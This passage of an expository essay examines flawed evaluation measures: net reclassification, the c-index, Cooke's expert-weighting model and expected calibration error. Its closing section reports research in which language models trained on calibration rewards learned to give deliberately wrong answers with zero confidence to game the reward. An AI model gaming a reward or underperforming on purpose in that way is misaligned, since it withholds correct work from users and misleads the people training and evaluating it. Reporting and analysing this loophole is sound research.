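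*Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* makes a more careful case for studying reclassification. The review recommends using tables with categories that matter for treatment and comparing predicted and observed risks in each cell. This seems reasonable, since a marker that never moves anyone across a treatment threshold will not change anyone's care. But this argument supports the table more than the NRI. The review also accepts the IDI for well-calibrated models and warns that the category-free NRI may mislead, especially if the marker is not normally distributed.

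That warning matters because the category-free index can fail even when both models are perfectly calibrated. For example, an informative marker could split the earlier group with a 90% risk into a tenth with a risk of 99% and the rest with 89%, and the group with a 10% risk into a tenth with a risk of 1% and the rest with 11%. A new model that predicts these risks correctly improves the Brier score from 0.0900 to 0.0891. But its category-free NRI is −1.2, because the predictions for nine tenths of each group move slightly towards the average and the index counts only the direction of each change. The IDI, which accounts for size, is correctly positive at 0.004. Checking calibration therefore fixes the problem for the IDI but not for the category-free NRI.

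### The concordance index

The concordance index, or c-index, is older and even better known than the net reclassification index, and it has a related fault. It extends the AUC to data on when events happen. It is the share of pairs in which the model gave the higher risk to the person who had the event first, counting only pairs in which one person had it before the other. Researchers often use it to judge predictions for a fixed date, such as the chance of dying within five years. Blanche, Kattan and Gerds (2019) proved in *The c-index is not proper for the evaluation of t-year predicted risks* that the true risks do not always get the best c-index for such predictions.

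In their counterexample, everyone has the same 63% chance of an event within one year (the unit of time is arbitrary), and a marker affects only the timing. Events within the year tend to come almost immediately at one end of the marker's range and near the end of the year at the other. A model that correctly predicts a 63% risk for everyone has a c-index of 50%, no better than a coin toss. A model that wrongly gives higher one-year risks to the people with early events has a c-index of 61.9%. It scores higher because it is good at predicting who will have the event first, even though the task was to predict each person's risk of having it within the year.

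This cannot happen if people with a higher event rate at one time also have a higher rate at every other time. Many standard survival models assume this, but the assumption can fail. Surgery, for example, can raise the risk of death in the first weeks and lower it afterwards. Researchers cannot check the condition by inspecting their own model, because it concerns the true rates.

Blanche and colleagues recommend a time-dependent AUC, which compares people who have had the event by the chosen date with those who have not. No model can score higher than the true risks on this measure, and in the counterexample both models score 50%. The choice of measure can also matter with real patients. For a model that predicted the return of kidney cancer within five years, the time-dependent AUC was 81.3%, while one version of the c-index, calculated over 17 years of follow-up, was 67.2%. The c-index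 is still suitable if the aim is to predict the order of events.

### Replacements and continued use

A calibrated model and an overconfident one with the same ranking get the same time-dependent AUC, so it should be reported with a measure that also depends on calibration. *The index of prediction accuracy* (Kattan and Gerds, 2018) proposes a rescaled Brier score, which is 1 minus the model's Brier score divided by that of a benchmark that gives everyone the average risk. In the first example, the true model scores 0.64 and the overconfident one 0.63. The difference is small, as it should be for a five-point exaggeration, which makes the NRI of 1.6 look even stranger.

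For deciding whether to use a model in a clinic, even the Brier score may be the wrong measure. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* makes that objection while also describing the NRI as "debunked". Its equal weighting of all thresholds does not suit doctors who care about only a narrow range. Net benefit deals with this by using the threshold to set the relative harm of the two mistakes. If doctors treat everyone with a predicted risk above t, it is

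(treated people who would have the event)/n − (treated people who would not)/n × t/(1 − t).

At the 7% threshold, the true model has a net benefit of 0.462 and the overconfident model has 0.446, so net benefit ranks them correctly. A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) is a guide to comparing these curves with treating everyone or no one.

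Researchers can test whether a marker carries any information with a likelihood-ratio test, which checks whether adding the marker to the model raises the probability of the observed outcomes by more than chance would explain. In the simulated population of 10,000, this test detected the useful marker and found no significant effect for the four useless ones.

The index is still used, including to evaluate AI systems. *CARDINAL Predicts Cardiovascular Risk From Non-contrast Cardiac CT* (2026) evaluates an AI system that estimates cardiovascular risk from heart scans. It reports a category-free NRI of 1.059 over a standard coronary calcium score at a ten-year horizon. Under a different rule for labelling patients' outcomes, the NRI was 0.255. The predictions were for patients held out of training, but Pepe and colleagues' useless markers also passed that kind of test. The system may well be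 better than the calcium score, but either NRI could come partly from a difference in calibration.

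## Weighting experts by performance: Cooke's classical model

When nobody can measure a quantity in time for a decision, governments and companies often ask several experts and combine their answers. The simplest way is to weight every expert equally, but in 1988 the mathematician Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed weighting them by their results on test questions. Analysts have since used this method, called the classical model, to study volcanoes, ice sheets, food-borne disease and nuclear safety. A reversal, in which the worse expert scores higher, does extra damage here because it also gives that expert more influence on the final answer.

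Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe a study of the damage from invasive species that ships brought into the Great Lakes. Nobody can observe what the fisheries would have earned without the invaders, so nine experts estimated it. They also answered 13 questions about 2006, such as the weight of fish landed, and official reports later supplied the answers. The experts' calibration scores on those questions, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from about a billionth to 0.45. Two of the nine experts received all the weight.

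### The procedure

1. The analyst collects seed questions, often about ten, whose answers the experts do not know but the analyst knows or will soon learn.
2. For each seed, and for each question of real interest, every expert states three values. The expert believes the truth has a 5% chance of lying below the first, a 50% chance of lying below the second (the median) and a 95% chance of lying below the third.
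3. These values mark off four bins, which should catch the truth with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). The analyst counts how many of the N true answers fell in each bin and divides by N to get the observed shares s.
4. The likelihood-ratio statistic T = 2N Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ) measures the mismatch. It is zero if the shares equal the stated probabilities.
5. The calibration score C is the p-value of T, the chance of a mismatch at least that large if the expert's probabilities were right and the seeds were independent. The analyst reads it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.
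6. The information score I rewards narrow ranges. For each seed, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains the truth and every expert's values, and extends it by 10% at each end. If bin k covers a share rₖ of that interval, the score is Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/rₖ), averaged over the seeds.
7. Each expert's weight is proportional to C × I, or zero if C is below a cut-off. The pooled forecast is the weighted average of the experts' distributions. Analysts usually choose the cut-off that gives the pool itself the highest C × I on the seeds.

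Calibration dominates the product because, within a panel, calibration scores typically differ by several orders of magnitude and information scores by a factor of about three. An expert therefore can't make up for poor calibration with narrow ranges, and the weights are often extreme. In 15 of 33 studies from 2006 to early 2015, the version with one fixed weight per expert gave all the weight to one person.

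### A p-value as a weight

A p-value measures the strength of the evidence against a claim, so it depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the error. Suppose an expert answers ten seeds and the true values fall in the four bins 2, 4, 3 and 1 times. Then T is 3.56 and the calibration score is 0.31. The same proportions over twenty seeds double T and lower the score to 0.07. A second expert, with counts of 3, 8, 7 and 2 on twenty seeds, has shares at least as close to the stated probabilities in every bin, but scores 0.27, lower than the first expert's 0.31 on ten seeds. This reversal only affects comparisons between experts who answered different numbers of seeds.

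Within a panel, a perfectly calibrated expert's p-value is roughly uniform between 0 and 1, however many seeds there are. If two such experts' scores were independent, they would differ by a factor of ten or more 10% of the time, and an expert half as informative as the other would still get the larger weight 25% of the time. Large gaps are less common when experts answer the same seeds, because they share some of their luck. Luck averages out of the Brier score over many questions, but adding seeds to the classical model only makes the scores of miscalibrated experts converge, towards zero.

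Convergence is also slow. In *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, Cooke (2013) simulated a severely overconfident expert whose 90% ranges contained the true value only 60% of the time. This expert outscored a perfectly calibrated one 24% of the time with five seed questions and 14% of the time with ten. A single question can matter a great deal even in a larger test. In a study of atmospheric dispersion with 23 seed questions, the leading expert had 77% of the weight. Removing one question cut that to 41%, while removing a different one raised it to 100%.

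The calibration score also ignores how far an estimate is from the truth. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, describe two experts who gave the same 90% ranges on ten seeds. Their medians matched on six seeds, and on the other four only one expert's medians were exactly right. The formula counts a true value equal to the median as falling in the lower bin, so that expert's counts across the four bins were 1, 6, 2 and 1 instead of 1, 4, 4 and 1. This expert got a calibration score of 0.39, while the less accurate expert got 0.83.

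Exact hits are rare, but near misses can lower the score just as much. An expert whose medians are slightly too high on all ten seeds has counts of 0, 10, 0 and 0 and scores 0.001, however small the errors. Another expert, whose medians are far too high on five seeds and far too low on the other five, but whose ranges are wide enough to contain every answer, scores 0.55. Most people would still prefer the first expert's estimates, although that expert did make a false claim, since the truth should have fallen above the median about half the time.

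Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, argue for ignoring distance because seeds come in different units. An analyst cannot sensibly add an error of a billion bacteria to an error of 25 micrograms per litre. That is a good reason to avoid raw distances, but it does not justify using the p-value as a weight. Hanea and Nane warn against reading much into the gap between 0.39 and 0.83, and suggest treating any score above about 0.05 as good, but the weighting formula gives a score of 0.83 more than twice the weight of a score of 0.39.

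The information score has a separate weakness because it depends on who else is on the panel. Suppose one expert states 40, 50, 60 on every seed and another states 30, 50, 70, and the truth always lies between 40 and 60, so their calibration scores are equal. Their information scores are 0.52 and 0.02, which gives the first expert 97% of the weight. If a third expert joins and states 5, 50, 95, the reference interval widens and the first two scores become 1.21 and 0.62. The ratio of the first expert's weight to the second's falls from 28 to about 2, though neither has changed an answer.

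### What "asymptotically strictly proper" guarantees

Cooke's defenders describe the rule as asymptotically strictly proper. Nane and Cooke (2024) explain the term in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*. Suppose each question has an outcome in the same fixed set of categories, and the expert regards the questions as independent. As the number of questions grows without limit, the expert gets the best expected value of C × I only by stating the average probabilities he or she believes. The proof requires a cut-off strictly between 0 and 1, but the theory does not determine its value.

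This guarantee concerns one expert's incentives as the number of seed questions goes to infinity. It does not ensure that honest reporting is the expert's best strategy with ten seed questions, that the better of two imperfect experts gets more weight, or that the pooled forecast will be good.

A small example shows how much the limit matters. Suppose an expert's honest values on a scale from 0 to 100 are 30, 50 and 70. Halving the range to 40, 50 and 60 raises the information score from 0.55 to 1.15. If the honest distribution is roughly normal, the narrower ranges contain the true value about 60% of the time instead of 90%. With only two seeds, the average calibration score falls from 0.56 to 0.33, so the average product rises from 0.31 to 0.37 and the expert scores better by exaggerating (ignoring the cut-off). With five seeds, Cooke's simulated calibration scores average 0.50 for the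 honest ranges and 0.23 for the narrower ones, so honesty scores slightly better, at 0.28 against 0.26. The advantage of honesty grows with more seeds because the overconfidence becomes easier to detect.

The theorem also assumes fixed categories, but in practice the experts set the boundaries of the bins. Someone who knows only safe outer limits for each quantity can make the true value fall in any bin they choose. With twenty seeds, they could give one range that is absurdly high, one that is absurdly low, nine medians that are certainly too high and nine that are certainly too low. The counts would be 1, 9, 9 and 1, for a perfect calibration score of 1, while an honest and calibrated expert averages about 0.5. An analyst who looked at the answers would spot the trick, but the score doesn't reflect it because it depends only on the counts.

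### Seeds that share a cause

The p-value in step 5 assumes that the seeds are independent, and often they are not. One panel on political violence estimated the number of terrorist attacks in 2016 in each of eight regions. If attacks surged worldwide that year, most of the true answers would land in the experts' upper bins. An expert could have given sensible odds for every region and still look badly calibrated, because the test would count one surprise up to eight times.

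Calleo (2026) worked out the size of this effect in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*. For a calibrated expert with many independent seeds, T behaves like a sum of three squared standard normal variables, ξ₁² + ξ₂² + ξ₃². With dependent seeds, it behaves like λ₁ξ₁² + λ₂ξ₂² + λ₃ξ₃², and positive dependence makes every λ at least 1. The average of the three λs is the design effect. Dividing the number of seeds by the design effect gives the effective number of seeds, which is the number of independent seeds that would provide about the same evidence.

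Calleo then simulated calibrated experts and counted how many had a calibration score below 0.05, as about 5% of them should. The seeds were random points on a square, and nearby points had similar surprises. The table shows the results for independent seeds and for the most strongly dependent seeds in the simulation.

| Seeds | Below 0.05, independent seeds | Below 0.05, dependent seeds | Dependent seeds, corrected score | Effective number of dependent seeds |
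|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9% | 14.3% | 8.9% | 6 |
| 20 | 4.3% | 24.8% | 10.3% | 9 |
| 30 | 5.2% | 39.1% | 10.8% | 10 |
| 50 | 5.9% | 57.1% | 12.9% | 11 |
| 100 | 6.1% | 68.4% | 8.9% | 13 |

More seeds make the problem worse, because the formula treats each one as new evidence. The 68% figure is for 100 seeds, far more than real panels use. The published studies that Calleo examined had 7 to 21 seeds. For that range, the simulation suggests about 14% to 25% if dependence is this strong.

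The error is larger for poorly informed experts. Well-informed experts have already allowed for part of the common cause, so their remaining surprises are less alike. In a simulated panel with 20 seeds, 25.5% of calibrated but poorly informed experts scored below 0.05 on the usual score, compared with about 9% on the corrected score.

The simplest correction divides T by the design effect. Cooke's software already does this through a setting called calibration power, but analysts had no statistical basis for choosing its value. Calleo estimates the value from the pattern of surprises across related seeds. The corrected scores in the table come from a refinement that simulates the distribution of T directly. The refinement still rejects too many calibrated experts, partly because analysts cannot fully distinguish a shared surprise from a shared bias with only one set of true answers. If every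 answer is higher than an expert expected, the world may have changed or the expert may always guess low.

Calleo recalculated the scores of 453 experts in 45 published studies under several assumed design effects. With the usual score, 75% of the experts were below 0.05. The share dropped to 61% at a design effect of 1.5 and to 53% at 2. Even a design effect of 1.25 moved more than 5% of the total weight in 29% of the studies, and a design effect of 2 did so in 44%. The top expert changed less often, in 9% of studies at a design effect of 2. Because the design effects were assumed, these results show how sensitive the scores are but not how dependent the seeds were.

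Calleo could estimate the dependence in three of the studies, where 18 to 21 seeds carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Correcting for it raised one expert's score from 0.011 to 0.107 in a study of oil and economic growth. In the study of political violence, all 15 experts had scored below 0.001, but one held 98% of the weight. The correction reduced that to 85%, and the panel still looked poorly calibrated. Other reasonable assumptions about which seeds were related gave noticeably different scores for individual experts.

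A fairer calibration score did not produce a better pooled forecast. Calleo simulated panels of eight experts with 20 seed questions and tested the pools on 40 new questions, using a proper score scaled so that equal weights score 1 and lower is better. In a panel where half the experts were miscalibrated and dependence was strong, weights without a cut-off scored 0.834 with the usual calibration score and 0.858 with the corrected one. The usual score penalizes all experts too heavily, but it penalizes the worst experts most, which happened to help. The cut-off did more harm than the dependence. When Calleo chose it in the standard way, the pools scored 0.960 and 0.977, barely better than equal weights.

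### Rewarding honesty or quality

An alternative is to give experts a strictly proper score on each question and add up the scores, as the statistician Robert Winkler proposed in 1969. Cooke has long opposed this. Nane and Cooke argue that such scores reward honesty, which is different from quality, and give two examples.

In the first, an expert gives each of 100 coin tosses a 50% chance of heads. The expert's Brier score is the same whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times, although 100 heads would discredit the forecast. A calibration test would detect the difference. But the Brier score would also rank this expert below anyone who had noticed that the coin was biased, and the weights depend on such comparisons.

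In the second example, two forecasters each predict rain on 1,000 days, using the probabilities 5%, 15% and so on up to 95% for 100 days each. The first is perfectly calibrated. For the second, it rains on 1% of the days assigned each probability below 50% and on 99% of the days assigned each probability above 50%. The second forecaster gets the better Brier score, 0.09 against 0.17. Nane and Cooke, who report double these values, regard this as a failure of the score because the second forecaster's probabilities are so inaccurate.

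The Brier score is the better guide here. Suppose someone carries an umbrella whenever the forecast exceeds a certain threshold. For any threshold between 5% and 95%, they will get wet less often and carry the umbrella needlessly less often if they follow the second forecaster. At a threshold of 50%, the second forecaster's advice is wrong on 1% of days and the first's on 25%. A pure calibration test would give the second forecaster a score near zero, and the cut-off would then discard the more useful forecaster.

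The argument about units is harder to answer, since ordinary proper scores for quantities depend on the scale. Nane and Cooke tried to avoid this by replacing each true answer with its percentile in the expert's own distribution and applying the continuous ranked probability score to the result. The new score has no units, but they acknowledge that it is not proper. It also treats an answer at the 40th percentile exactly like one at the 60th, so an expert whose medians are always somewhat too high can score as well as one whose errors go both ways.

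### Performance weights against equal weights

Performance weights might still improve forecasts, whatever the faults of the score. They beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined in 2017, when tested on the same seeds used to set them. This is weak evidence, because the analyst picks the weights to do well on those questions. In the Great Lakes study, the performance-weighted pool had about 14 times the combined score (C × I) of the equally weighted pool over the full set of 13 seeds. When Colson and Cooke set the weights on about 80% of the seeds and tested them on the rest, the ratio was 1.02.

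Robert Clemen raised this problem in 2008. He removed one seed at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng used the same approach. In 2008 they found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but in 2009 they found none across 40.

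Cooke replied that leaving out one seed question at a time is biased against performance weights, because it raises the weight of whoever did badly on the missing question. Suppose one expert gives heads a probability of 80% and another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. If the experts are weighted by the likelihood of these results, they count equally and the pooled probability of heads is 50%. If one of the tails is left out, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the pooled probability of the missing tail is 32%. When each toss is left out and predicted in this way, the likelihood of all ten results is about 100 times lower than under the original pool.

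The example is less damaging than it looks, because it starts from an exact tie. For independent tosses, the leave-one-out logarithmic score, averaged over every sequence the coin could produce, equals the expected score of weights set on nine tosses and tested on a new one. The example mostly shows how unstable such weights are. The objection is stronger when researchers pool predictions made with different weights and calculate a single p-value for the whole set, because that averaging argument no longer applies.

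Later studies split the seeds into larger groups. Franco Flandoli and colleagues did this for five data sets in 2011. Colson and Cooke report that performance weights generally had better calibration in that study, although Calleo lists the paper among critiques of the model. Justin Eggstaff and colleagues tried every possible split in 62 studies and found that performance weights did better in 45. Colson and Cooke applied a corrected version of Eggstaff's program to their 33 newer studies. When 80% of the seeds were used to set weights, performance weights had the higher combined score in 26 studies. This result would have a probability of 0.001 if the two methods were equally good.

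That result is less impressive than it sounds, for two reasons. First, the performance-weighted pools had only about 75% of the equally weighted pools' calibration score on new questions, and won because they had twice the information. Second, most of these studies had about ten seeds, which leaves two for testing. As the example of the halved ranges showed, an expert can raise the expected combined score on two questions simply by being overconfident. This is harder with larger test sets, where the advantage of performance weighting was smaller. Performance weights won in 22 of 33 studies with half the seeds held back (p = 0.04), and in 20 with 70% held back (p = 0.15). But holding back more seeds leaves fewer for setting the weights, which handicaps performance weighting, so these results do not settle the matter either.

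Evidence from measures other than the combined score is mixed. In Eggstaff's data, the truth was closer to the performance-weighted median than to the equally weighted one in 74% of 75 million predictions, though these came from heavily overlapping splits of 62 studies. Nane and Cooke compared typical percentage errors across 49 studies and found 95% for both equal weights and the standard version of performance weighting, which gives each expert one fixed weight.

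However, differences between experts are not just luck. In 2021, Marti, Mazzuchi and Cooke examined the possibility that they are, which they called the random expert hypothesis. Nane and Cooke tested it by shuffling the answers to each question among the members of a panel 1,000 times, which removes any lasting difference in skill. In 38 of 49 studies, the real experts' calibration scores were more spread out than in the typical shuffled panel. If skill made no difference, the probability of a result that lopsided would be less than 0.0001.

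Differences in skill can still explain only a small part of the variation in a panel's answers. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Nane and Cooke looked at where the true value fell in each expert's distribution. The same questions surprised nearly everyone, with differences between questions explaining 55% of the variation in that position and differences between experts explaining less than 2%.

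Shared surprises also weaken the cross-validation results. If related seeds fall on both sides of a split, an expert who happened to be right about one world event gets credit for it twice, once when the analyst sets the weights and again in the test. Calleo therefore recommends keeping related seeds on the same side of the split. Colson and Cooke suggest that analysts cross-validate within each study and consider equal weights where performance weights do better only on the seeds used to set them.

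## Calibration error used as a score

Cooke's method measures an expert's calibration with a p-value. Machine-learning researchers usually measure a model's calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between the probabilities a model states and how often the events happen. They sort n forecasts into bins, often ten of equal width. If bin k holds nₖ forecasts that average cₖ, and the event happened in a share fₖ of those cases, then

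ECE = Σ (nₖ/n) |fₖ − cₖ|.

A calibration error of zero is the best score. Theorists often give every distinct forecast its own bin, as Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026) do in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*.

A low ECE means people can take the stated probabilities at face value, but ECE is a poor way to rank forecasters. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, imagine a place where it rains every other day. Someone who says 50% every day has an ECE of zero. Someone who says 95% before each rainy day and 5% before each dry one has a worse ECE, 0.05, although almost anyone would prefer those forecasts. The Brier score, where lower is better, ranks the two correctly, giving the first forecaster 0.25 and the second 0.0025.

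A little algebra shows what ECE leaves out. Take all the days with the same forecast c, and let f be the share of them on which it rained. Their average Brier score is

(f − c)² + f(1 − f).

Averaged over all days, (f − c)² gives the calibration part of the Brier score, and f(1 − f) gives the refinement part. Refinement measures how mixed wet and dry days are among days with the same forecast, so it is zero if the forecaster has separated wet days from dry ones perfectly.

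| Forecasts before rainy and dry days | ECE | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% and 25% | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 95% and 5% | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.0025 |

ECE ignores refinement, which reflects a forecaster's knowledge of the weather. Good calibration doesn't require that knowledge. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can guarantee good calibration in the long run, whatever the weather does, by using the past record and some randomness to choose forecasts.

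### Calibeating

Foster and Hart asked whether a forecaster can gain calibration without losing expertise. This is easy once the outcomes are known. If it rained on 40% of the days with a 70% forecast, changing each 70% to 40% removes the calibration error and leaves the refinement part unchanged. They contributed a way to do this day by day, which they call calibeating. It replaces each forecast with the frequency of rain on the earlier days that had the same forecast.

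Suppose the original forecaster says 75% before every rainy day and 25% before every dry one. After one forecast of each kind, rain has followed every 75% and no 25%, so the calibeater forecasts 100% and 0% instead from then on. The Brier score falls from 0.0625 towards zero. Foster and Hart prove that, for any sequence of weather and forecasts, the method in the long run lowers the Brier score by at least the calibration part of the original score. The corrected forecasts may not be calibrated themselves, but a more complicated, randomised version guarantees that they are.

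*Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2025) shows that a calibrated forecaster also has a vanishing calibration error under every other bounded proper score. Calibeating under the Brier score does not always carry over to other scores, because an improvement in Brier refinement can be a loss under the spherical score. The simple averaging method works for every proper score that changes smoothly enough with the forecast.

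Given a long enough record, someone else can correct a forecast's calibration, but nobody can improve the constant 50% forecast without new information about the weather. Calibration is still worth having. Foster and Hart prove that the calibration error, computed with a user's own losses, equals the user's regret from taking the forecasts at face value, which is how much the user could have reduced those losses by responding differently to each stated probability. Someone who relies on the constant 50% forecast has no such regret, but the forecast doesn't help them decide which days to carry an umbrella.

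### Bins and small changes

ECE also depends on where the bins begin and end. Suppose the forecaster who always said 50% starts saying 50.1% before rainy days and 49.9% before dry ones. With ten equal bins, the boundary at 50% now separates the two forecasts. It rained on every day in the upper bin and on none in the lower, so ECE jumps from 0 to 0.499. With five equal bins, both forecasts fall between 40% and 60%, and ECE stays at 0. The Brier score improves slightly, from 0.25 to 0.249, as it should when each forecast moves slightly closer to the outcome.

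The number of bins can also change how real models rank. In *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied versions of an image classifier that were saved during 40 training runs and then given a standard correction for overconfidence. When they changed the number of bins from 5 to 2,000, the relation between the usual calibration error and accuracy reversed. For some numbers of bins, the error rose again late in training, so better classifiers looked less well calibrated.

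### Why hedging pays

The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argued in 1985 that a calibration score over a limited number of forecasts is improper. The score gives forecasters a reason to ignore specific evidence about each case and announce the frequency in a larger, less relevant group, because that frequency is easier to predict.

For ECE, this happens because forecasts that were too high offset those that were too low within a bin, but not across bins, since the formula takes the absolute value of each bin's error before combining the bins. Giving everyone the same forecast puts all the errors in one bin. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, prove that replacing every forecast with the average forecast never raises ECE, whatever the outcomes, and that the same holds for the other calibration measures then in use.

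The table shows approximate expected scores for 1,000 cases whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Forecast | ECE, 10 bins | ECE, 100 bins | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true probability of each case | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.167 |
| 50% for every case | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.250 |
| 52% for every case | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.250 |

The true probabilities have the worst ECE in both columns. They are perfectly calibrated, but each bin holds only some of the cases, so the observed frequencies differ more from the forecasts by chance. The constant 52% forecast scores better even though it is miscalibrated and uninformative. A larger sample shrinks the penalty for reporting the true probabilities if the number of bins is fixed, but not if every distinct forecast has its own bin. Hartline and colleagues give an example in which the true probabilities are drawn at random between one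 third and two thirds. Reporting them gives an ECE of at least one third, while always forecasting 50% gives an ECE close to zero.

### Truthful calibration measures

*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) calls a measure truthful if forecasting the true probability gives the best, or nearly the best, expected score. The paper studies forecasters who see each outcome before making the next forecast, so they can use later forecasts to offset calibration error from earlier bad luck.

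In their example, days come in blocks of three. A fair coin decides whether it rains on the first day, the second is always dry and the third is always wet. An honest forecaster says 50%, 0% and 100%. A strategic forecaster makes the same forecasts, except that it also says 50% on the second day if the first was wet, or on the third day if the first was dry. Each block then has one wet day and one dry day forecast at 50%, so the strategic forecaster's ECE is zero. Over 300 days, the honest forecaster's ECE averages about 0.013, because heads and tails rarely come up equally often. But the strategic forecaster's Brier score is twice as bad, 0.167 against 0.083.

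Such gaps are common. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that when events are independent and their probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, a strategic forecaster can always do much better than an honest one in the long run on the smooth calibration error, a version of ECE that replaces bins with gradually changing weights. Qiao and Zhao (2025) note in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* that U-calibration, which measures how much better one fixed forecast could have served any user, has the same weakness.

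The Brier score would restore truthfulness, but it does not measure calibration. A forecaster who correctly gives every fair coin flip a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated and still scores 0.25. Haghtalab and colleagues wanted a measure that is truthful, approaches zero for calibrated forecasters and stays above zero for miscalibrated ones. They calculate the smooth calibration error on a random half of the days and average over all such selections. A forecaster trying to game the measure no longer knows which past errors to offset, so an honest forecaster's error is at most a constant multiple of the lowest achievable error.

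If all forecasts are made before any outcome is known, as on most AI benchmarks, exact truthfulness is possible. Hartline and colleagues split the forecasts into two bins at a random point between 0 and 1. In each bin they add up the differences between forecast and outcome and square the total. They then add the two squares, divide by the square of the number of forecasts, and average over all possible splitting points. If the true probabilities are pᵢ and the forecasts are qᵢ, the expected squared total in a bin is

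(Σ(qᵢ − pᵢ))² + Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

The last sum is the effect of chance. Its total over both bins is the same whatever the forecaster predicts, so hedging cannot reduce it. The usual squared version of ECE divides each bin's total by the bin's size, so chance adds more to the score when the forecasts are spread over many bins.

In the example with 1,000 cases, the new measure gives 0.00017 for the true probabilities, 0.00025 for the constant 50% and 0.00065 for the constant 52%, which is now the correct order. For calibrated forecasters, its expected value is the Brier score divided by the number of forecasts. Lu and colleagues extend the approach to more than two outcomes and prove that a more informative calibrated model never has a worse expected error. Their versions also kept a stable relation with accuracy when the number of bins changed. This is not very surprising, because among well-calibrated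 models these measures are proper scores on a different scale. They differ from proper scores when a model is miscalibrated, because the part due to miscalibration remains in a large sample while the rest shrinks towards zero.

When outcomes arrive one at a time, no calibration measure can be exactly truthful. Gokul and colleagues illustrate this with a series of fair coin tosses followed by an equal number of certain events. For example, rain might have a 50% chance on each of ten days and be certain on the next ten. There is a 1 in 1,024 chance that the first ten days are all dry. An honest forecaster's record then shows ten forecasts of 50% and no rain. A strategic forecaster who keeps saying 50% through the wet days ends with rain on exactly half of the twenty days. Any measure that favours calibrated records and ignores the order of the days must give the strategic forecaster the better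 score, and the full proof also covers measures that depend on order. But Gokul and colleagues construct a measure under which the possible gain from strategy shrinks almost exponentially with the number of forecasts. It subtracts an allowance for chance from the smooth calibration error and adds a small multiple of the Brier score.

### Training language models on calibration

Unlike a weather forecaster, a language model that states its confidence can influence the event it is predicting, because it also chooses the answer. Lu and colleagues show that this makes even a truthful measure fail. If the chosen answer has probability p of being right, the chance term is p(1 − p), which is as small for an answer that is almost surely wrong as for one that is almost surely right. They fix this by adding a small penalty for wrong answers, which changes the term to 1 − p², so it falls as p rises.

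In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) observed the loophole in training. They used different rewards to train Qwen 2.5 (3B), a small open language model, to answer questions and state its confidence from 0 to 100. The table gives results on BigMath, a collection of mathematics problems.

| Reward in training | Accuracy | ECE (lower is better) | Accuracy minus Brier score (higher is better) |
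|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 67.4% | 0.317 | 0.357 |
| Logarithmic score only | 0.01% | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| Brier score only | 0.01% | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| Correctness plus Brier score | 66.8% | 0.024 | 0.515 |

The two models with almost no correct answers have the best ECE. Both rewards are proper, but a model that accurately states its chance p of being right still has an expected Brier penalty of p(1 − p). This is 0.21 when p is 30% and zero when the answer is certain to be wrong, so a model can avoid the penalty by giving a wrong answer with a confidence of 0. Some of the trained models replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The remaining ECE of 0.005 is an artefact of the software, which recorded a stated confidence of 0 as about 0.5%. The Brier score of the stated confidence would also rank these useless models first, so replacing ECE with a proper score is not enough when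 the model controls whether its answer is correct.

Rewarding correctness as well as calibration does not always remove the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. As an earlier section explained, a model that gets one point for a correct answer plus the logarithmic score will score higher on average by answering wrongly if its chance of being right is below about 65%. With a doubled Brier penalty instead of the logarithmic score, the threshold is 50%. Tan and colleagues tested these rewards on questions about short texts, and removed some of the texts to make the questions harder.

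| Reward in training | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, medium | Accuracy, hard | ECE, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 0.551 |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.024 |
| Correctness plus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.041 |
| Correctness plus Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 0.064 |

ECE ranks the models trained with the three confidence-based rewards in exactly the reverse order of their accuracy. The accuracy losses are proportionally largest on hard questions, as one would expect if the model gives up on questions it is unlikely to get right. Not every model loses accuracy. Qwen 3 (4B), a newer model, reached 79% on difficult mathematics with the logarithmic reward, against 45% when rewarded for correctness alone, although badly formatted answers complicate that comparison.

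Tan and colleagues prove a condition for a safe reward. The reward must be proper, and when the stated confidence is close to zero, it must be at least as high for a right answer as for a wrong one. With the Brier score alone, a right answer at zero confidence gets −1 and a wrong one gets 0, so the reward fails the condition. Adding one point for a right answer makes the two rewards equal, which just meets the condition.

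### Reading a published calibration error

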